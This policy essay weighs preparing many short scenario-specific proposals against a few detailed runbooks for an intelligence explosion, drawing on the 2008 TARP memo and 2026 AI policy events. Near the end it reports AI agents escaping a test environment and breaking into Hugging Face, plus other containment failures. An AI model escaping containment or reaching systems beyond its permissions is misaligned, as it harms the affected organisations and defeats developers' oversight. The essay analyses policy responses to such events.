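# Preparing Policy Proposals for Uncertain Futures After an Intelligence Explosion

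## Why proposals are prepared before an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research, and then research in general, so much that decades of progress happen in years. AI systems do part of the work of improving AI, and the improved systems then do more of that work and do it better. If each doubling of research effort yields less than a doubling in the performance of AI software, each round of this loop adds less than the one before and progress levels off. If it yields more, progress accelerates until it reaches a limit, such as the supply of chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

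The early part of the loop is already running. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside evaluation of how much AI has sped up research at one of the leading developers. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic now makes AI progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The evaluators would not be surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

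### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort, measured as the number of human researchers it would take to match it, was growing about 25-fold a year on the trends of early 2025. The cost of running a model of given ability fell about tenfold each year, and the hardware available for running models grew about 2.5-fold. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share. Once AI effort matches human effort, which they think is likely within two decades and possible well within one, the total grows at AI's pace. In their pessimistic case, training runs stop growing on the day of parity, no feedback loop ever starts, and the remaining trends slow by about 30%. AI research effort still grows fivefold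 a year, or about ten-million-fold over ten years.

Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers find the easy discoveries first and people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. In a standard model of economic growth that includes both effects, achieving a century of progress in a decade takes a roughly 600-fold increase in research effort. Experiments, laboratory equipment and drug trials would slow things further, so MacAskill and Moorhouse round up to 1,000 and multiply by ten, which gives 10,000. Even the pessimistic case exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. The weakest part of the estimate is the factor of ten for physical work, which they assume rather than derive. They argue that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could raise the average even if high-energy physics made no progress, and that abundant AI labour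 could plan each experiment far better than people do now. That is reasonable, but a century of progress made up largely of mathematics and software might force fewer hard decisions than the last century did.

Institutions do not speed up when research does. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the years after 1925 at ten times their actual pace. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Equivalently, technology would advance at its actual pace, but everyone would be awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A government in that position would want some of its answers written in advance.

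An intelligence explosion would require decisions about large matters that are hard to reverse. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. An army and civil service of loyal AI systems would remove that check, so someone has to decide who may command such systems and which orders they should refuse. New weapons, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of tiny drones, raise questions about what to ban and what to defend against. By one estimate, one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar.

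Other decisions have almost no precedent. If some AI systems turn out to be conscious, or if nobody can tell, legislators will have to choose what protection to give them. Extending "one person, one vote" to every running copy would let whichever system copied itself fastest decide elections. Rules for claiming resources in space also have little precedent. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a country or company that took control of the energy and materials elsewhere in the Solar System could dominate all others without fighting. Governments would also have to decide whether to share income more widely, since most of it would go to the owners of capital and land if machines did most of the work.

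### What can wait for later AI

One argument against preparing policy proposals now is that alignment is the only thing worth preparing for. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is not aligned with human interests, it will take over and nobody will need policies on issues such as asteroid mining. If it is aligned, people can ask it to write those policies, and it will do a better job than a committee working today.

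MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. They give drug discovery as an example of work that can wait. If AI will soon find drug candidates far faster than people do, extra manual searching now helps only until that AI arrives, and the AI's output will then far exceed what the earlier search produced. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, since both will probably come late, when better help is available. But they think the argument fails for much of the rest.

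Some challenges arrive before any AI that could deal with them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. Asking a later, wiser system to undo the coup would not help, because the group would control that system. One reason to expect this danger earlier than a takeover by AI acting alone is that AIs will find a takeover easier with the help of willing people who already hold some power. AI that distorts public debate may also spread before AI that could help govern it. The case for preparing proposals early is hard to reject, because nobody can guarantee that AI able to handle these challenges will arrive before they do.

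Other challenges arrive after the opportunity to deal with them has passed. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected states to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and observed that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Rules settled in 2027 might therefore still apply when AI has made asteroid mining or missions to other stars practical. The 2027 date now looks doubtful. The natural occasion for new agreements was UNISPACE IV, a United Nations conference that Austria has offered to host. *UNISPACE IV negotiating document vers. 08.05 final*, from the UN's office for outer space affairs (UNOOSA), includes the possibility that the conference would endorse first principles on space resources as a step towards a legal framework. But in June 2026 the UN's space committee, which has 110 member states and takes every decision by consensus,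 could not agree to hold the conference in 2027, as Martinez (2026) recounts in *COPUOS at a turning point*. The committee also failed to adopt a report on its own session, which left it without an agreed agenda for the following year.

The space example looks less accurate as a forecast than it did sixteen months ago, but the argument for preparing early has arguably become stronger. This is because MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and that better AI advice would not necessarily shorten the process much. If states need years to agree on the date of a conference, they will not have time during an intelligence explosion to settle who owns the Solar System.

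An opportunity can also close because people learn something. At present nobody knows whether the United States or China will reach superintelligence first, so both could gain from a binding promise that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose the weaker side puts its chance of winning at 20%. A guaranteed fifth of the world's resources is the same on average as a one-in-five chance of all of them, but a state that cares more about having enough than about having everything will take the guarantee. The stronger side can reason the same way about a guaranteed 80%. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign. It would also have no reason to keep a promise it had already made, and the two authors concede that making such commitments credible is very challenging. Drafting a text early preserves the chance of a deal but does not provide enforcement,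 and without enforcement this is the weakest of their examples.

Finally, early work can change who gets help from advanced AI, and when. In early 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in Washington or London could not easily use the best models available to the public. New procurement rules, confidentiality agreements with developers and staff training could fix that in advance. During an intelligence explosion, a delay of a few months might mean that officials got help only after a problem had arrived. Developers also have to decide what sort of adviser an AI system will be. For example, a system instructed both to uphold the US Constitution and to obey the President needs guidance, written beforehand, on what to do when the two conflict. Access might also be limited to a handful of company leaders or extended to nearly everyone. These choices matter even to people who hope to leave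 hard problems to aligned AI, because that plan depends on officials having the AI, trusting it and asking it the right questions.

Another objection is that AI takeover is so likely that other preparation is a distraction. In the online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one critic put the risk at about 90% and called for a global moratorium on superintelligence. Moorhouse replied by comparing someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%, assuming they agree on everything else. Work on preventing takeover matters 60 times as much to the first person, while work on all the other challenges matters about 0.4 times as much (40/99). At the critic's 90%, the other work still has about a tenth of the value it has for the person at 1%. The critic would reject even that figure, because he thinks the only way to survive is not to build superintelligence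 at all, which would make the other preparations unnecessary.

### Contingent proposals and their depth

For the problems that cannot wait, people can mostly prepare written proposals. A contingent proposal is a policy, law, treaty text or plan written in advance, for use only if certain conditions arise. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse sketch restrictions on claiming resources beyond the Earth that take effect only if an intelligence explosion has begun, or only once the space economy has reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. An organisation's portfolio is the whole set of proposals it prepares, judged together rather than one by one because proposals can share a weakness. Ten treaty drafts that all presuppose friendly relations between Washington and Beijing may each look sensible, but all of them could fail at once if those relations break down.

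A scenario describes one way events could go, and planners use it to test or shape proposals. It is not a prediction, although its writers may have meant it as one. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed for accuracy in *AI 2027*, their account of the coming years, which has two endings, one in which the leading developers race and one in which they slow down. A planner who believes neither ending can still learn something by asking whether a proposal would work in both.

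Planners need scenarios because they work under deep uncertainty, which means that experts cannot agree on a model of how things work, on the probabilities, or on how to value the outcomes. Experts disagree about takeover risk, for example. Forecasts have also missed: in August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the model that Lifland and colleagues use gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, but METR's figures imply that it was. With errors that large, planners can hardly weight each scenario by its probability, add up the results and choose the policy with the highest total.

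A policy window is a short period when decision-makers are willing to adopt changes they would otherwise reject. An accident or a frightening demonstration of a new weapon can open one. People who already have a text ready then have an advantage. A proposal's depth is how fully it has been worked out. The table shows the rule on space claims at five levels of depth. MacAskill and Moorhouse supply the first level and some of the second; the higher levels are hypothetical.

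| Rung | What exists | The rule on space claims |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A sentence or a page | Restrict claims on resources beyond the Earth once an intelligence explosion has begun |
| Memo | The options, the likely objections, the bodies that would have to act | A comparison of an outright ban, a requirement of UN approval and an informal norm, for the Solar System and for other stars |
| Drafted text | Wording that a legislature or conference could adopt | A treaty article with a definition of "claim" and a test for when the explosion has begun, such as AIs doing half the work of machine-learning researchers |
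| Agreed text | Wording that the necessary parties have accepted | The same article, signed by the main space powers and dormant until the test is met |
| Rehearsed plan | Named people who have practised carrying it out | Officials in each capital who have run an exercise in which they confirm the test, notify one another and refuse a launch licence |

Existing proposals are at different stages of development. Stefan Torges's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, listed among the papers in Forethought's *Our research*, is about as developed as a memo. It outlines several kinds of work, including legislation on how governments may use AI and oversight of one branch of government by another. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities, is an agreed text, but only Anthropic had to agree to it. *AI is dramatically accelerating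 AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's condition for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company must observe or expect AI capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Even with this precise wording, people disagreed about whether the condition had been met. Anthropic told investors that it might meet the condition imminently, while Cotra, reading METR's report, thought that it already had.

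The later stages of preparing a policy proposal require different resources from the early ones. One good analyst can produce an idea in a day and a memo in a few weeks, and AI systems make a first draft of a treaty article easy to produce as well. Agreement requires other people's consent, which money secures slowly if at all, and rehearsal takes the time of officials who have other work. An organisation with a fixed budget can therefore bring many proposals to an early stage or a few to a late one, and it must choose before it knows which scenario is coming.

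Society may not have long to choose policies for the period after an intelligence explosion. Writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. People therefore need to decide which proposals to prepare in that time, how many, and in how much detail.

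## The case for many cheap proposals, each fitted to one scenario

One way to prepare is to write a short proposal for each of many scenarios and to finish only the one that events call for. A think tank might spend its year on fifty memos instead of two draft treaties, and expect nobody ever to use most of them. The argument for working this way has four premises:

1. Even the likeliest scenario will probably not happen.
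2. The first days of work on a proposal add more than later days do.
3. When a scenario arrives, a proposal written for it does better than a general one.
4. Someone can deepen a short draft once its scenario looks likely.

If all four are true, most of the money spent on developing proposals in detail in advance goes to scenarios that never happen, and a broad portfolio gives decision-makers a fitted starting point in more of the futures they might face.

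Even the most likely scenario is unlikely to come true in full, because scenarios combine many details. A story with five independent details, each 70% likely, has a 17% chance of being entirely right. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) accepts this premise but concludes from it that investments tailored to one scenario are a poor bet and that governments should build general capabilities instead. This is a strong objection to spending a lot on one scenario, but a weaker one to spending a little on each of fifty, since the planner then needs only one of the fifty to come close to what happens.

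The premise also depends on how finely a planner divides up the future. If three scenarios cover every possibility, at least one has a probability of a third or more. But a scenario that broad contains very different situations, and no proposal can fit them all closely. The premises about likelihood and fit are therefore in tension, because narrowing a scenario lets a proposal fit it more closely but makes the proposal less likely to be needed.

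Fitting a policy to one scenario helps when the planner gets the scenario right. In its economic policy framework for the United States, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes a temporary loss of jobs from a lasting fall in demand for human labour. A general policy on unemployment would be wrong in one of these cases. Unemployment benefits proportional to former wages suit people who will be back at work within months. If displacement lasts for years, Anthropic argues, benefits should move towards a common floor, and some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm by tying income more tightly to employment.

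However, a proposal written for one scenario may fail if the real one differs in an important detail. An influenza pandemic headed the UK government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its pandemic plan still failed when COVID-19 arrived. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, which was the defining feature of COVID-19.

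### Lists sorted by scenario

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) sorts nine policy ideas by how severe the effects of AI might be. The ideas came from economists and policy experts, including members of Anthropic's advisory council and participants in a symposium in Washington. Four are for nearly all scenarios, including faster permits for data centres and power lines, and a subsidy of $10,000 a year for employers who create trainee positions. Two are for a world in which many workers lose jobs or wages. These are a programme to help displaced workers, starting at about $700 million a year, and taxes on computing power or AI output. The last three, for faster and more disruptive change, are public investment funds with stakes in AI, a value-added tax, and new sources of revenue such as a low-rate tax on business wealth.

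Each idea gets a few paragraphs, usually with the name of the person who proposed it. The entries fall between an idea and a memo, with a description of the mechanism but little about who would have to enact it or what opponents would object to. They are also less detailed for the worse scenarios. The ideas for mild and moderate disruption include some dollar amounts, but the ones for fast change don't include the size of the fund or the rate of either tax.

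In June 2026, Anthropic developed the list into what Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes as the first economic policy framework from a leading AI developer. The framework has three tiers, for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and above any historical peak. The first two are now full memos. On wage insurance, for example, which tops up the wages of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs, Anthropic cites American evidence that the policy pays for itself and less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. For the worst tier, it names candidates such as a universal basic income but writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

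This is a problem for the premise that a short draft can be deepened later. Eight months of work went mostly into the scenarios that resemble past recessions, because those have a history to study. The scenario furthest from experience, for which officials would most need a text, still had only a list of names. One of Anthropic's proposals, an investment account for every American that grows along with the economy, must start before the disruption is visible, or the accounts will hold too little to matter.

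*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) covers more ground in less depth. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. Their four scenarios are an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development, a US government project to dominate AI, a continuation of light regulation, and a standoff in which countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage. For these scenarios they list about 400 research questions, such as how to measure the American lead in AI or which computers inspectors would need to monitor after a halt. These questions are less developed than even one-page ideas, and Barnett and Scher concede that many are still one or two steps away from a well-defined research project. The scenarios also depend partly on what governments choose,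 so work on a coordinated halt may make one more likely, as Barnett and Scher hope it will.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, sets out five scenarios, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", but no policy proposals. In the slow case, as Global Government Forum reports in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), people use AI widely, but legal, social and safety limits restrict its autonomy, and the economy gains little. In the fast case, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, many people lose their jobs, and developers neglect safety as they race. The Government Office for Science says on every page that the report is not a statement of government policy, and it offers to help departments apply the scenarios, which leaves departments to write the proposals. Anthropic's later tool for exploring economic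 futures also leaves out policy responses, as Fortune reports in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, matches five scenarios to responses of a line or so each. It summarises a one-day meeting in March 2025, at which the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, brought together about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. If AI stalls, governments should promote its adoption and strengthen cyber defences. Three scenarios involve superintelligence: several rival systems under human control, a single one under human control, and one that nobody controls. The response to all three begins with "international cooperation". That phrase hardly amounts to three fitted proposals,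 since a treaty between rivals would differ greatly from an agreement with a single dominant power. A proposal needs some detail to fit its scenario, so there is a limit to how little work can go into it.

### The "Break the Glass" memo of 2008

The premises about working early and deepening the work later are hard to test on AI policy, because nobody has yet had to use these lists in an emergency. But the US Treasury used a short prepared proposal in the 2008 financial crisis.

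After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in mid-March 2008, Treasury economist Phillip Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo on what to do if things got worse. According to Swagel (2009), it went through more than a dozen drafts in March and April. It covered four options: buying banks' bad mortgage assets, insuring those assets, buying shares in the banks themselves, and refinancing risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans. The two men expected losses of about $250 billion and envisioned a $500 billion fund. In Marketplace's *The man in charge of TARP* (2018), Kashkari described the memo as ten pages with "No details just concepts". In April, they and Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson took it to Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke under the title "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan", as McCormick recounts in *Break the Glass* (2023). Paulson and Bernanke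 thought it reasonable but saw no chance that Congress would agree, so they shelved it.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on September 29, and the S&P 500 share index fell almost 9% that day. An amended version became law on October 3. By then Paulson was turning towards buying shares in banks. His staff wrote the terms between October 9 and 13, and on the 13th the heads of the nine largest American banks accepted the government's money. The Treasury set aside $250 billion for these purchases and eventually spent about $245 billion. On November 12 Paulson announced that he would not buy the mortgage assets.

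*Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), whose writers helped design the share purchases, explains the switch from buying bad assets to buying shares. A dollar spent on bad assets removes a dollar of them, while a dollar of new capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses, lets the bank lend eight to twelve dollars. The assets included more than 20,000 different mortgage securities. The Treasury planned to price these by auction, but it could not have held even small test auctions until about December. A standard share contract would work for every bank.

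The memo mainly contributed a set of options that the right people already understood. When staff worked late into the night on September 17, they knew the choices from the spring, including buying shares. The memo also included the diagnosis that the banks were short of capital as well as cash, so the remedy had to come from the Treasury and Congress rather than the Federal Reserve. Officials had to replace or supply nearly everything else: the sum, the preferred option, the legislation, the terms for the shares and the organisation to run the programme. Kashkari, who took charge of the programme, had guessed that he would need perhaps a dozen staff, but six months later he had hired 140.

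This supports the premise that early work is the most useful, at least for a simple measure. The ten pages written in April saved some argument in September, and more detail might have been wasted. The Treasury had worked on a more developed plan for share purchases, in which the government would match whatever private investors put in. By October banks could not raise private capital on acceptable terms, so staff had to write a new plan in four days.

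Buying assets was different because it depended on a complicated auction that nobody could improvise in a week. An earlier start would have helped, though perhaps not enough. Swagel writes that the auctions were dropped mainly because, by late October, the $700 billion looked too small to buy assets on a useful scale and still keep a reserve for failing companies. This suggests that planners can leave a measure as a short concept for longer if a standard contract can carry it out than if it needs a new process.

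Adding detail to a draft late also takes time, which an intelligence explosion may not allow. Congress took thirteen days to turn the three-page request into law, and markets fell throughout. AI could speed up the drafting more easily than the vote.

The case is weaker evidence for preparing for many scenarios than it first appears, because all four options addressed a single scenario, in which banks ran short of capital. The memo included no option for a run on money market funds, which many Americans considered as safe as bank accounts. In September investors withdrew about $200 billion from these funds in two weeks, and the Treasury put together a guarantee within days. The case therefore supports preparing several options for one scenario, rather than one option for each of several scenarios. Most of the evidence also comes from the people who wrote the memo or ran the rescue, and they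 have some reason to remember their preparations favorably.

### Objections to breadth

There are too many possible scenarios to write a proposal for each. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future produce 1,024 combinations. The Canadian workshop used only three variables: five paths for AI capabilities, the degree of human control over AI, and the number of leading developers. With two levels of control and three of competition, that makes 30 combinations, and the workshop considered five. Defenders of breadth can reply that a new scenario needs a new draft only if it changes what somebody should do. For example, a rule on who may command military AI probably doesn't need to change with the unemployment rate. This reply is sound, but it concedes part of the case for fitting each proposal to one scenario, because the portfolio becomes more general each time a planner uses one draft for several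 scenarios.

Another objection is that a list of scenarios reflects what its writers fear. After September 11, 2001, the US government drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios to guide emergency planning. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of them concerned terrorism; the other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic. Officials then used the scenarios to list the capabilities the country needed. Counting how many scenarios call for each capability would make the bias look like a finding. A capability useful only against terrorists could score up to 12, while one useful only in natural disasters could score at most three, however often hurricanes strike.

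The AI lists have similar slants. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, and they give it about sixteen pages and the sabotage standoff five. Many of their questions on the other scenarios are about how to get from those to a halt. Anthropic needs data centres, and it lists faster permits for them among the policies that suit nearly every scenario, though it also includes taxes that would reduce its own profits.

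A single detailed plan suffers more from the same weakness, as the UK's influenza preparations showed. With a list, readers can at least notice what is missing, and organisations with different fears can add their own entries. Planners can also reduce the bias by deciding in advance which dimensions the scenarios must vary along. But none of this helps with a danger nobody has thought of, and more lists will not help much if the organisations writing them share a worldview.

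Finally, a thin draft may not survive review by lawyers and politicians. The Treasury's three-page bill would have barred any court from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Swagel reports that this caused immense controversy, and Congress responded with a special inspector general, an oversight panel and audits. He came to see the bill's brevity as a communication mistake. Congressional staff also filled the gaps in ways that made asset purchases harder. They insisted that the government receive warrants, which are rights to buy shares in the selling firm later at a set price. Bidders then had to price the warrants and the mortgage assets together, which complicated the auctions.

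The thin bill did pass in thirteen days with its core intact, and a longer one might have fared no better in the first vote. Kashkari remembered members of Congress saying that calls from the public ran 99 to one against the rescue, and few of the callers were probably objecting to the drafting. The law also included a broad clause that let the Treasury buy any financial instrument if stability required it. Jester and colleagues had doubted the plan to buy assets and wanted that flexibility, which made the switch to buying shares possible. Swagel believes that an open request to buy shares would have won no Republican votes in the House. If he is right, Congress would have rejected a detailed proposal that fitted the crisis perfectly, even though it passed a vague one.

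The Treasury also had a reason for keeping its draft thin that applies less often to AI policy. Officials feared that if they asked Congress for emergency powers and were refused, they might set off the collapse they wanted to prevent, so they could not test a full bill on Congress first. Most AI proposals carry no such risk, so drafters can publish them and let opponents find the weak clauses while there is still time to rewrite them.

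## The case for a few proposals worked out in depth

The opposite way to use a preparation budget is to pick the one to three crises that look most likely and plan for them down to individual tasks. The main argument for this is speed. People have little time to think in a crisis, so they act on what they have already studied, written or practised. An organisation without a plan spends the decisive days working out whom to call.

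The US government experienced some of this in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that companies with early access warned of danger to critical infrastructure. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes what followed. In early June the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model. At the end of June it lifted both restrictions. Leicht and Phillips-Robins doubt that a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority will make anyone reliably safer. They warn of another crackdown if the next surprise is a powerful model that anyone can download, because officials cannot write standards for evaluating such models at the last minute.

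In a memo for an event in early 2026, one AI policy worker argued that each organisation should keep a runbook, a detailed list of tasks that staff can start at once, for its one to three most likely crises, and revise it twice a year. The model is February 2020, just before COVID-19 pushed everything else off the political agenda. Many of the memo's intended readers expected AI to upend the world within two or three years. But when the author asked what they would do once politicians suddenly started listening, they had few plans beyond flying to Washington and talking to everyone they knew, and the author had not finished a runbook either.

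A runbook is also useful before any crisis, because its writers can work backwards from its tasks to what they need to do now. If one task is to brief the chair of a congressional committee within a day, someone has to get to know the chair's staff in advance. This may be the best part of the argument, since knowing the staff is useful even if a different crisis comes. The author expects most organisations to guess wrong about which crisis is coming, but still thinks an imperfect plan is better than none.

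The memo also acknowledges a danger in being ready to act: an organisation that declares an emergency too early discredits itself and others who share its concerns. The author worries little about this, expecting fear of embarrassment to make people start too late rather than too early. That is plausible for cautious think tanks, but less so for campaigners who already believe the emergency has begun.

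### What depth adds to a text

Since drafting costs little, most of the extra money spent on a deep proposal pays for other work, such as having lawyers check whether an agency has the power to do what the plan requires. The White House's restrictions on Mythos show why this check matters, since a company that doubts an order's legality can challenge it just when the government needs quick compliance.

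Depth also means having allies. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* (gabsherm) argues that members of Congress take their cues from people they already trust, often their own staff, and that groups that have spent years getting to know those staff are heard first. It recommends preparing text that is short enough to anchor a negotiation and sound enough to survive scrutiny, and showing it to the relevant officials before they need it. By this standard, a two-page bill that 30 congressional aides have read and criticised is deeper than a 200-page bill that nobody has opened.

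The people carrying out a plan also need to know their roles. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended contingency plans for AI risks in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025). It also called for regular tabletop exercises, in which officials, companies and nonprofits talk through a simulated incident. An exercise can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, which is hard to discover by rereading the plan.

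None of this is quick to obtain. *The Scramble*, an essay from September 2026, applies the point to agreements between rival states, using the Cuban Missile Crisis as its model. Leaders who must suddenly negotiate limits on AI will have to verify them with the spies, satellites, inspectors and export records they already have, because a better system that is still in development will not help them.

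### Prepared texts and prepared people

The early-2026 memo supports its argument with the responses to September 11, the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. Only the September 11 example is mainly about prepared proposals. After the attacks, the US government turned earlier reports on intelligence and law enforcement into law. Surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks, as gabsherm recounts.

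The other two cases are mostly about prepared experts. By 2008 Ben Bernanke had spent his academic career studying financial panics and the Great Depression, while Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Federal Reserve, knew the markets and the people who ran them. In 2020 Anthony Fauci drew on about three decades of relationships and experience with epidemics. The Treasury had its ten-page memo in 2008, but officials had to replace or supply most of the details. gabsherm mistakenly counts that year's three-page bill as a text drafted months ahead, but the Treasury wrote it in September.

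Cybersecurity offers a clearer example of a prepared text. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack in 2020. A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew heavily on them. The recommendations probably improved the law and gave it supporters, but Congress took more than a year to pass it, which was enough time to write a good bill without them.

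These cases are therefore stronger evidence for preparation in general than for runbooks. If Bernanke's knowledge was what mattered most in 2008, an organisation might do better to train people and place them in government than to revise a checklist every six months. But expertise takes decades to build, so an organisation that expects a crisis within two years can only find existing experts and make sure they have read the plan.

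### Prepared texts in the autumn of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By late August, as LawAI notes, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures. In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told policymakers that the window for AI policy was open, and the following months were a small test of who had proposals prepared.

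The early-2026 memo's author has heard from some people that planning inspired by it was very helpful in responding to the Hugging Face incident. This is slight evidence, because it comes second-hand from the person whose advice it supports, without names or any account of what those people did differently.

The texts themselves are a better record. OpenAI, Anthropic and the legislators all worked from documents they had published in June, six or seven weeks before the disclosure.

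The legislators' text was the most developed. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*). On 23 July they introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from the leading developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). OpenAI had made its disclosure only two days earlier, so the disclosure can have had little influence on the bill. Because a bill already existed, Representative Suhas Subramanyam could seek to amend it in August by adding language on containing models, and he pressed for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill did not get a quick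 vote, however. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which called on companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing an evaluation, so on a plain reading that rule would not have covered them. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) pointed Congress back to the blueprint but proposed further requirements. Companies would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, and promptly notify an affected organisation if a model got around its security during development or testing and reached protected systems. Lehane also wanted shared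 standards for when development should slow or stop, whereas the blueprint had mostly asked for better measurement and democratic control of the pace. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to support.

Someone who favors working proposals out in depth would hope a prepared text works roughly like this. The blueprint got a detail wrong, and its writers fixed it within two months of the disclosure because the rest was already in place. Yet they had assumed that the incidents worth reporting would happen after release, and no review caught the error before a real event revealed it.

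Anthropic's text changed more as it became more detailed. Its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, would have given the government legal authority to block or delay deployments that posed catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). The framework also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to keep companies from shopping for the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

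The match was loose. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Evaluators could certify themselves. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer of blocking a model, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. But Hashim credits the bill with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research.

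A court procedure might be one way to carry out the framework's commitments, but self-certification is harder to reconcile with them. Whoever drafts a bill from an outline has to settle dozens of points that the outline left open, and can settle them in their own favour. People who endorse an outline should therefore expect to read the bill as well.

Campaigners influenced Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill mainly by criticizing it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within days of the leak, Anthropic conceded that its wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The full text gave critics more to object to than a summary of the June principles would have.

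The claim that nobody has time to think holds for executive decisions like the ban on Mythos, which officials made in days. Legislators had more time that autumn. Almost three months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the leak of Anthropic's bill, and there was still an opportunity to legislate. Legislators with no text in July could have written one by October. So a plan for a president or a regulator has to be ready to use, but a bill for Congress can probably begin as a good memo.

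### The Credit Suisse plan

After 2008, governments agreed on standards for resolution, the orderly handling of a failing bank at the expense of its investors rather than taxpayers. Swiss and foreign regulators spent years preparing to apply them to Credit Suisse, one of the world's largest banks. But when the bank collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities did not use the resolution plan and instead arranged a merger with its rival UBS. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally and wrote the standards, examines why in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023).

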